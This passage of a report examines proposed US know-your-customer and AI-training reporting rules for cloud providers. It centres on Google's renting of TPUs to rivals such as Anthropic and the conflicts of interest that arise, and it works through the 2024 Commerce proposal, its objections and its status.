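# Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers that rent AI chips to their rivals: the case of Google

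## Google's AI chips, the rivals that use them, and customer checks

Know-your-customer rules require a business to establish who its customers are and, in some cases, to tell the government about them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Providers would have to identify their foreign customers and report those training large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Google is an awkward fit for these rules because it also develops its own AI models, and some of the customers it might have to check are its rivals.

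Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is both a customer and a rival of Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports from Anthropic's final prospectus that it must pay Google a minimum of about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has guaranteed no other cloud provider more. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Google also sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers.

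If the law required Google to find out who stands behind a customer like Anthropic, and to notify the government when that customer trains a large model, Google would have to collect facts about a competitor's most closely guarded work. This is hypothetical, because Anthropic is an American company and the 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers. But Anthropic already worries about what its cloud suppliers can learn. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that these suppliers could "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs.

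### What a TPU is, and how a company rents one

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error slightly, then repeats the process many times. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor fetches numbers from memory, does a calculation and puts the result back, which wastes time and electricity when the same kind of calculation recurs trillions of times. Inside a TPU, thousands of small multiply-and-add units sit in a grid and pass their results directly to neighbouring units. This design makes the TPU fast at multiplying grids of numbers but poorly suited to general-purpose computing.

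Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and renting them to outsiders in 2018. Most other developers relied on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same job, and the TPU took about a decade to gain real momentum outside Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s TPU Chips Find an AI Sweet Spot Decade After Debut* (2025). A single chip is of little use to a developer at the leading edge, so Google wires TPUs together into large groups that behave much like one machine during training. A full group has 4,096 chips in the fourth generation (v4) and 9,216 in the seventh, called Ironwood.

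Most customers rent the hardware through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which provides computing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their own choosing. The customer opens an account, chooses the type, number and location of the chips, and connects over the internet. Google supplies the building, the electricity, the chips, the network between them and the software that keeps one customer's machines separate from another's. The customer brings its own code and data and takes away the trained model. The natural unit for measuring these rentals is the chip-hour, meaning one chip reserved or used for one hour, so a thousand chips held for a day come to 24,000 chip-hours.

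Small users can rent a few chips for an afternoon, but large developers sign up years ahead, partly because capacity is scarce and partly because short notice is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and gave this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter. A developer at this scale therefore can't easily leave a supplier it distrusts, because it has already committed the money and a replacement, if it could find one, would cost more.

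### Why governments watch computing power

A government worried that powerful AI models might help with cyberattacks or weapons, or give a rival state a military advantage, can keep track of chips more easily than models or ideas. A finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and the ideas behind it spread through papers and the people who know them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide. The owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Chips and the hours they run can be counted. Finally, very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a rule needs to bind only a few firms to have wide effect.

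Regulators have set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25. These thresholds are rough measures because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing. A model below a threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it two years earlier. But a regulator can apply a threshold before a model exists, which isn't possible with a test of the model's abilities.

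Export controls can stop a chip at the border, but a customer abroad can rent the same chip in an American data centre and use it remotely. Customs officers won't see this, but the cloud provider will see an account, a payment and the number of chips in use, so officials turned to the provider for information.

### Know your customer, from banks to clouds

The model for such a duty comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records and report large cash transactions so that investigators could trace money. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress ordered minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The resulting rules, which took effect in 2003, require banks to have a customer identification program. Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of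 birth. It must then check these details against documents or other records within a reasonable time.

An investigator may learn very little from the name on an account if it belongs to a shell company. US regulators therefore added a rule that has required banks since May 2018 to identify the beneficial owners of most corporate customers. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. For banks, this meant anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company, plus one person who runs it. The bank also monitors how the customer uses the account and files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when something looks wrong. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report and protects the bank from being sued over it.

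Much of this also applies to cloud computing. A cloud customer has an account, can hide behind a shell company and can use the service for something other than its stated purpose. The bank's commercial position carries over less well. Banks sometimes compete with the businesses they serve, but the customers they report are usually in other industries. A cloud provider that develops AI models is reporting on companies in its own industry, and it would report the size and timing of their training runs, which is information a competitor would want.

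### Google's several roles

Google designs the TPU with Broadcom, an American chip company that has committed to designing and supplying future generations through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Google also trains Gemini, whose app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). When chips are short, Google has to choose between its own researchers and its customers. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that his first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier", Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*.

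Xinhua reports that Google Cloud's revenue was $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment is about $16.5 billion a year if spread evenly over the contract. At the third-quarter pace, that would be about 13% of Google Cloud's revenue, from a single customer that is also a rival. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the commitment at about 4% of yearly revenue for Alphabet as a whole.

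Google also owns part of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that the final prospectus puts its stake at 13.4%, or about 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83. Google had put about $23 billion into the company before the offering and bought roughly $10 billion more in a private placement at the same price. These figures apply to late 2026; The New York Times, working from court documents, had put the stake at 14% in March 2025. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the 14.99% also cited in coverage of the listing is a contractual ceiling on Google's ownership, which Google can waive.

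Google's stake in Anthropic consists of non-voting Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves mainly for strategic business partners. They generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google can therefore profit from Anthropic but cannot steer it through shareholder votes, though it has other ties to the company. In a March 2026 agreement, it offered up to $20 billion in further financing, which Anthropic could request until December 2030 if it met certain revenue targets and other conditions. Zinner notes that this sum would fall by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering, so the November purchase has probably halved it.

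Google also sells Claude. Many businesses buy access to Anthropic's models through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. Such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic acknowledges that these arrangements give the providers a view of its pricing and commercial terms. Google therefore learns a good deal about Anthropic through ordinary business even without a reporting rule, and a legal duty to report would add to that knowledge.

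The net effect of these interests isn't obvious. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and rents chips to it, so it benefits when Claude does well. But Google keeps all of the profit from Gemini and only about an eighth of any gain in Anthropic's value, which suggests that where the two products compete directly, the shareholding reduces the rivalry without ending it. Anthropic was more pessimistic in its prospectus, where it called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

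Google discloses very little of this. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners filed with the US securities regulator in 2026, and found that Alphabet never names Anthropic and refers to the recipient of the $20 billion financing commitment as "a private company". The public knows the size of the relationship mostly because Anthropic went public and had to disclose it.

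### Who rents TPUs from Google

The best-documented training run by a competitor on Google's chips is Apple's. In July 2024 Apple published a technical paper, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, on the models behind the AI features of its phones and computers. Apple trained the larger model, which runs on its servers, on 8,192 TPU v4 chips, in eight blocks of 1,024 joined by a data-centre network. It trained the smaller model, which runs on the device, on 2,048 chips of a later type, the v5p. Both clusters were Cloud TPUs, Google's rental product, according to the paper. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini.

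Anthropic uses TPUs on a much larger scale. It became a Google Cloud customer in 2023, and on 23 October 2025 the two companies announced an expansion. Google Cloud (2025) promised access to as many as one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) That capacity is consistent with the number of chips, since an Ironwood chip draws about 1,000 watts, according to heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*, and a million would need about a gigawatt before counting cooling and other equipment.

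Apple and Anthropic differ widely in how quickly their chips could reach the 10^26 operations of the 2023 executive order. A v4 chip can perform at most about 275 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a reasonable rate for a well-run training job, Apple's 8,192 chips would need nearly three years. An Ironwood chip can perform up to about 2,300 trillion operations a second at the same numerical precision, so a million of them at half speed would need about a day. Nobody is likely to devote a million chips to one training run, and Anthropic needs many of its chips to answer users' questions. A count of chip-hours also means little without the type of chip, because 10^26 operations take about 200 million chip-hours on v4 and about 24 million on Ironwood.

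Accounts differ on what Anthropic does with its TPUs. heise reports that Anthropic uses them to run finished models, with Amazon remaining its main partner for training. Google Cloud announced that Anthropic would both train and serve Claude on them. The difference matters because a rule about reporting large training runs would cover only training. The companies' own statements deserve more weight, and they are compatible. In its announcement of the same deal, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner", which does not rule out training on Google's chips too, and described a strategy of spreading its work over Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

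The figures in Anthropic's share-offering documents changed during the autumn of 2026, and several versions are still in circulation. The first filing, of 26 October, gave the minimum commitment to Google as about $114.5 billion. An amendment a week later raised it to $121.3 billion, as Rijo reports, and the final prospectus kept that figure. An earlier press report gave a figure of $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether it covered the same agreements, so the filed minimum is the safer figure. Anthropic can escape that commitment only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy the breach. Anthropic has also agreed to buy additional TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but Google is only one of the providers supplying it.

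Google provides a large share of Anthropic's computing but far from all of it, so a report on Anthropic from any single provider would cover only part of its work. Rijo puts Anthropic's total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The guaranteed payments to Google are a little under 14% of that total. Anthropic has also built software that distributes its work among different chips and clouds, which Forlini describes as a way to keep costs down and avoid dependence on one supplier.

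The public record on OpenAI is thinner and rests on press reports. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had added Google Cloud as a supplier and had begun renting TPUs to help run ChatGPT. A few days later, OpenAI told Reuters that it was testing some TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported, citing a Google Cloud employee, that Google was not renting its most powerful TPUs to OpenAI. If that's right, Google was already treating one customer differently because it was a competitor, without any regulation requiring it.

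In August 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, signed a six-year contract with Google Cloud worth more than $10 billion, mainly for conventional servers, storage and networking, according to Reuters. That November The Information reported that Meta was in talks to rent TPUs from Google in 2026 and to install TPUs in its own data centres from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had signed a multi-year rental deal worth billions of dollars. Installing Google's chips in Meta's data centres would be a different kind of transaction from renting them.

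### Chips outside Google's data centres

Until 2026, a company that wanted to use a TPU had to use Google's cloud, where Google owned the chips, ran the data centre and held the customer's account. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in July 2026 that Google had delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter. She did not name the buyers. Ghoshal reports that the company had started to book a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027. Google still kept most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out.

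Sales still grew quickly. By the third quarter they were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, stressed on the same earnings call that buyers get a whole system, including compilers (programs that translate a developer's code into instructions for the chip) and other system software. Buyers therefore still depend on Google's software after the hardware leaves Google's premises, but Google no longer runs the machines or meters their hours of use.

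In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Anthropic will get access to approximately 3.5 gigawatts "through Broadcom", according to a Broadcom securities filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. This is in addition to the October 2025 deal. At Ironwood's power consumption, 3.5 gigawatts would power about 3.5 million chips, though heise expects the next generation to draw more power per chip, which would lower the count.

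Under such supply contracts, one company can design a chip, another own it and a third use it. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's interest-bearing notes instead of cash rent, according to documents attached to the first filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Forkast describes another structure, in which a special-purpose investment vehicle buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, where outside partners secure the site and power, manage the facility and lease the computing to Anthropic. In such a case, a regulator could regard any of several companies as the one that "provides" the computing, and Google might not be among them.

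Developers can also rent TPUs from other cloud companies, which run chips supplied by Google in their own data centres. The Information reported in September 2025 that Google had approached several smaller cloud companies about hosting TPUs and had reached an agreement with one of them, London-based Fluidstack, for a data centre in New York. Under this arrangement, a cloud provider still holds an account for whoever trains the model and can count the chip-hours, but that provider is the host company rather than Google, and it may have no model of its own to protect.

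## What the 2024 proposed rule would require of a cloud provider

The 2024 proposed rule would give cloud providers two main duties, each based on a different presidential order. The duty to identify foreign customers grew out of concern about hackers who rent American servers. The duty to report customers who train large AI models came nearly three years later. President Trump has since revoked one of the two orders.

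### Where the proposal came from

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021). It describes how foreign hackers rent servers from American providers, then move to other servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records. Foreign resellers of American cloud services make it easier for the hackers to hide. The order, which does not mention AI, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them.

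The Commerce Department published its proposed rule two and a half years after the deadline. It had asked for early input in September 2021 and received 21 comments. By the time of the proposal, the case for customer checks had widened from hacking to include AI.

Microsoft made part of that case. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, published *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint for regulation, and Microsoft began to promote customer checks under the name "KY3C". A company statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check* described this as an obligation "to know one's cloud, one's customers and one's content". In Technology Record's *Issue 30* (2023), Microsoft pointed to how banks verify identities and monitor transactions, and argued that the approach could also apply to AI.

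Microsoft was a competing provider, meaning a cloud provider that also develops AI models in competition with its customers. It rented out computing through Azure, trained some of its own models and was the main backer of OpenAI, so the companies it was volunteering to check included its rivals. That isn't a reason to dismiss the idea, but a company that large could also absorb the cost of the checks more easily than a small cloud company could.

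The most detailed early design came from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper proposed a threshold measured in total arithmetic operations, set at about the level used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could tell when a customer was getting close without looking at its code or data. The paper suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

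Above the threshold, the provider would identify the customer company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs would include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having funding of unclear origin, or requesting far more computing than leading models normally need.

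Egan and Heim recognised that a customer could stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, who would notice only if they compared records. Antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such records, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on what the law would allow. They also raised the possibility that large technology companies should keep similar records of their own computing use. They did not discuss cases where a provider and the customer it reports are rivals.

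President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most capable models report to the government directly, and to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report on foreign developers who rented American computing power. The order also warns about dominant firms that use computing power and cloud storage to disadvantage competitors, but its instructions on cloud reporting include no protection against this.

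The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024 and gave the public three months to comment. This one proposal covers both orders.

### Who counts as a provider, and who counts as foreign

BIS defined a provider as any US person that offers IaaS, so American resellers would have the same duties as the companies that own the data centres. The definition of IaaS clearly covers renting out TPUs. It also includes free trials, machines reserved for a single customer, and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the definition "intentionally expansive" in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

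Foreign subsidiaries of American providers fall outside the definition. BIS conceded this after early commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. The exclusion could matter a good deal, because large American providers often sign their European customers through European subsidiaries. The proposal leaves unclear whether BIS would treat such a subsidiary as a foreign reseller. If it did, the parent company would still have to make the subsidiary carry out the checks.

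The provider would have to establish whether the customer and each of its beneficial owners is a US person or a foreign one. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law, or anyone located in the United States. As in banking, the beneficial owners would include any individual who owns at least 25% of the customer. BIS added anyone who exercises "substantial control" over the customer, but did not define the phrase and asked the public what it should mean.

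An account would be exempt from the identity checks if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, so a single foreign beneficial owner would bring an American company's account under the checks. A provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to determine whether a customer is American, and couldn't simply take the customer's word for it. In practice, it would have to ask every customer some questions to find the foreign ones.

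### What the provider would collect, check and keep

Each provider would write down its procedures in a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a term taken from banking. For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider would collect at least:

- the name, address and places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
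- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The 2021 order also called for national identification numbers. BIS left them out because it considered them too burdensome to check and unnecessary for verifying identity, so a cloud provider, unlike a bank, would not have to ask for them. The log of internet addresses goes further than a bank's identity checks because it would show over time where the customer's staff are working.

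The provider would then verify the information before opening the account, using documents, other sources or both, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The CIP would also have to cover failed checks: when to refuse an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, when to close the account, and how a legitimate customer can resolve the problem. BIS left nearly all of these choices to the provider, hoping that small companies could adopt simpler procedures than large ones.

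Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. They could give access only to employees with a need to know, and could share the records with outsiders only if the law allowed it. The need-to-know restriction is the closest thing in the proposal to a barrier between the staff who check customers and the staff who develop competing products. But it covers only records kept under the rule, and the provider would decide who needs to know.

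Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its CIP. On the accompanying form, it would report its number of customers, describe its foreign customer base, list its foreign resellers, and give details of each foreign account whose holder it had failed to verify. It would also report what tools it uses to detect a large AI training run. The rule would not separately require providers to monitor customers for training, but a provider that reported no such tools would presumably attract attention. Commerce could demand a copy of the CIP within ten days, carry out its own assessment or request an audit.

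### Resellers, exemptions and penalties

A provider would also be responsible for its foreign resellers, whose customers it might never deal with directly. Each reseller would need a CIP that met the same standards, and the provider would have to collect these CIPs and certify them every year. If the provider learned that a reseller had failed to carry out its checks and had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

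A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it set up a programme to detect and prevent abuse of its services. The programme would list warning signs of malicious activity and need approval from the board or a senior manager. Commerce would also consider whether the provider helped police investigations and joined an industry group for sharing information about threats. An exempt provider would still have to report its foreign customers' large AI training runs.

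The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers through the "special measures" in the 2021 order. The Secretary could ban or set conditions on accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a foreign country where significant numbers of people use or resell American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary would first consult other departments and publish the reasons. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

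Government agencies and cloud providers could refer a foreign person to the Secretary for such a measure. The Secretary would then have to consider whether the measure would put American providers at a "significant competitive disadvantage" and how much it would disrupt legitimate business. The listed factors do not include whether the referring provider competes with the customer. Any measure would still have to be based on malicious cyber activity, so a provider could not get a rival banned merely for training a large model.

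Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a contract worth billions of dollars, the maximum would therefore be twice the contract's value. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The history of bank regulation suggests that enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalties. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did little to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

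### The report on AI training

A provider would have to file a report when it had knowledge of a "covered transaction", meaning a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large model whose "potential capabilities" could help someone carry out cyberattacks or similar activity. The proposal defines such a model in two ways.

One of the proposed rule's definitions covers models that have either the technical characteristics of a "dual-use foundation model" or other characteristics of concern, and that can also help with cyberattacks or related activity. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. BIS's examples of cyber activity range from finding software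 vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. Almost any capable language model can write persuasive disinformation, and Morrison Foerster warned that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model.

The other definition depends on technical conditions that the Secretary would publish later and update as the technology changed. A model that met these conditions would count without anyone having to assess what it could do. BIS suggested that the amount of computing used in training might be one condition but gave no number. It planned to set and update the conditions, including any computing threshold, through interpretive rules, which agencies can normally issue without asking for public comment.

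Under Biden's 2023 order, until the Secretary acted, a model would count if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre and connected by a fast network. A cluster at the minimum speed would need roughly 43,500 of Google's Ironwood chips and, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

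The temporary test for foreign customers of cloud providers applied only to clusters in a single data centre, so a developer that split one training run between two sites, each with 30,000 Ironwood chips, would fall outside it however long the run lasted. The same order's test for companies reporting their own models was broader because it used the 10^26 figure without any condition about the cluster.

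The proposed rule borrows its broad definition of "knowledge" from export-control law. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately disregards facts or tries to avoid learning them. A provider could not escape the duty by telling its staff not to look. But a responsible provider may also avoid looking, because it has promised its customers privacy.

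BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign developer, partly in computing credits, and must report the transaction if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model. Large cloud companies have financed AI developers in a similar way. In the remaining examples, an American company trains a model on a foreign company's behalf. The duty to report can arise partway through, if the model turns out to be more capable than planned. It falls on the company doing the training even when the machines are in someone else's building.

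The first report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning of it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to the provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The provider would have 15 days to respond if BIS asked for more information, and 15 days to correct a mistake after discovering it.

BIS's introduction to the proposal describes a report as covering the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. Under the text of the rule, the report would also have to include an estimate of the number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of AI chip, and information on training practices. It would have to explain how the trained model's parameters are protected, and list any security breaches from the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to a model's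 parameters or source code. The provider would certify that the report was true, correct and complete.

The rule would not forbid the provider to tell the customer about the report, as the law forbids a bank to do with a suspicious activity report. A CIP would have to explain how customers learn that the provider has disclosed their identifying information, so the customer would have some chance to object to a false report. But the proposal does not give providers the protection from lawsuits over their reports that banks have.

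### From a new account to a report

Suppose Sundvik AI, an invented developer in Oslo, applies through a Delaware subsidiary to rent chips from an American provider. The account is subject to the identity checks even though the subsidiary is a US person, because Sundvik's founder, a Norwegian who lives in Oslo, owns 40% of the parent company and is therefore a foreign beneficial owner. An investment fund holds another 20% and can veto the budget. The provider must judge whether that veto amounts to substantial control. If it does, the provider must also identify the individual behind the fund.

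Sundvik sends an extract from the Norwegian company register and a copy of the founder's passport. The fund's manager is slower to reply. The provider must decide whether it has enough to form a reasonable belief about everyone's identity. It could refuse the account or allow limited use while it waits, as long as its CIP provides for these options. A provider eager for the business will probably allow limited use.

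On 1 June, after the checks are complete, Sundvik rents 50,000 Ironwood chips in one data centre for 60 days. It says it will use them mostly to answer its users' questions, with some training. If Sundvik used the whole cluster to train one model at half the chips' peak speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in about 20 days. The provider has to judge whether this transaction "could result" in a reportable model. Read literally, it could, and the report is due by 16 June. But the provider would then also have to report nearly every foreign customer with a large enough cluster, whatever the customer was doing.

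The provider accepts Sundvik's explanation and files nothing. On 10 July a support engineer, helping with a network fault, notices that what looks like a single training job has been running on nearly all the chips for more than three weeks. The provider must decide whether the engineer's suspicion amounts to awareness of a high probability, and whether the company, and not just the engineer, has that knowledge. If the answer to both is yes, the report is due by 25 July. The provider may also have to explain why it didn't report in June.

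Much of the information in the report has to come from Sundvik. The provider knows the type and number of chips and can estimate the number of operations. It does not know when Sundvik expects to finish training, how Sundvik protects its model, or whether anyone has stolen its code in the past four years. The provider must ask, decide whether to believe the answers, and certify them. If Sundvik refuses to answer, the proposal doesn't specify whether the provider should file an incomplete report or cut off the customer in the middle of a training run.

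BIS may then ask follow-up questions about anything that raises national security concerns. By then, a provider that also develops AI models would have a written record of a competitor's training schedule, the size of its training run and its security failures.

### Objections to the proposal

Agencies usually answer comments on a proposal when they issue the final rule, so the replies in the 2024 proposed rule address comments from 2021, before the AI training report existed. The Department of Commerce summarised those comments without naming the commenters.

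Many commenters expected the checks to be expensive and asked for freedom to concentrate on the riskiest customers. BIS largely agreed. It let providers design their own programmes, allowed resellers to adopt their supplier's CIP, and offered the exemption for providers with good security. But its estimate of the total cost ran from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be much use. The range was so wide partly because BIS could not tell how many companies the rule would cover. It estimated that there were at least 25 providers, and reached its high estimate of 1,837 by adding every telecommunications reseller in the census data, although most of them probably don't sell cloud services.

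BIS also estimated that an AI training report would take 20 minutes on average. That seems far too low for a document that includes a customer's security history and that someone must certify as complete. Twenty minutes might be realistic for the shorter report described in the introduction.

The case for the rule's benefits was also weak. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had never published clear evidence of the threat or explained why this remedy would work better than others. ITIF noted that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks had by then lasted nearly a decade. BIS had already conceded part of this in the proposal, saying it could not count the attacks with certainty and lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

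Some early commenters doubted that the checks would catch anyone, since skilled hackers know how to get around identity verification. BIS noted this objection but didn't really answer it. The objection is strongest against the rule's original purpose, because anyone with a stolen card and a false name can rent a single server for a week. But large AI developers need thousands of chips and, as Egan and Heim point out, usually have to negotiate for them with a provider's sales staff. They could still hide behind a shell company, but the provider would have far more opportunity to notice.

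Commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that it had tried to ensure this, and that those laws either didn't protect the information or exempted it. It did not say which information fell into which category. A provider with European customers would have had to work that out itself, and a wrong answer could have led to penalties under US or European law.

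Other commenters feared that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if the Secretary could cut them off. ITIF argued in 2024 that the rule would create at least the appearance of American interference with foreign users. Egan and Heim, who supported customer checks, also worried that the United States would drive customers away if it acted alone. BIS responded mainly by modeling the special measures partly on the Treasury's sanctions procedures and by requiring the Secretary to weigh the harm to American providers before imposing a measure.

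Commenters also disagreed about definitions. Some wanted "provider" to cover as much of the industry as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software or development tools over the internet. BIS kept a broad definition of IaaS and asked for more comments. For the AI report, it asked the public to comment on the definition of the model and to suggest warning signs that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

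In its summary of the comments, Commerce mentions competition only as the risk of losing business to foreign clouds. None of the comments it describes mentions that a provider might have to check or report a competitor. This is understandable for 2021, when the proposal was about hackers and a provider had little to gain commercially from knowing who they were. The AI training report changed that, but BIS did not ask for comments on this.

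### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to propose an AI training report, along with the temporary threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce had not written that number into the proposed rule, so the report no longer has a definite trigger. The Secretary could still set one if Commerce went ahead with the rule, but the order that called for the report is no longer in force.

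The identity checks have a firmer legal basis because they come from Trump's own 2021 order, which seems to remain in force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the Congress that began in January 2025, still cites the order as part of the national emergency over cyberattacks. In June 2025 Trump changed two related cybersecurity orders, but not the 2021 order (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal also lists the 2021 order among its legal authorities and leaves out Biden's. Commerce could therefore drop the AI training report and finalize the rest of the rule.

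Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026, and it is unclear whether it has formally withdrawn the proposal or left it pending. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final version. Meanwhile, BIS has turned to its export-control powers, which it used to issue the November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips.

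## Customer checks under US export controls

US export controls forbid certain transactions unless BIS grants a licence, and a company has to work out for itself whether it needs one. This often depends on who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods, so the company has to find these things out to comply. The controls impose no general duty to identify customers and report on them, whereas the 2024 proposed rule would.

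A customer might face much the same questionnaire under either system. But a provider that must report can keep serving the customer while the government reads the report, whereas one that needs a licence has to wait for BIS, which may refuse it. Export controls also single out customers by country. A company from Shenzhen with fewer than 400 chips could trigger the November 2026 rule, while Sundvik AI, the invented Norwegian developer with 50,000, wouldn't.

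A wilful violation of the export controls carries criminal penalties as heavy as those in the 2024 proposed rule. BIS can also bar a company from exporting American goods, which a large cloud provider might fear more than a fine.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

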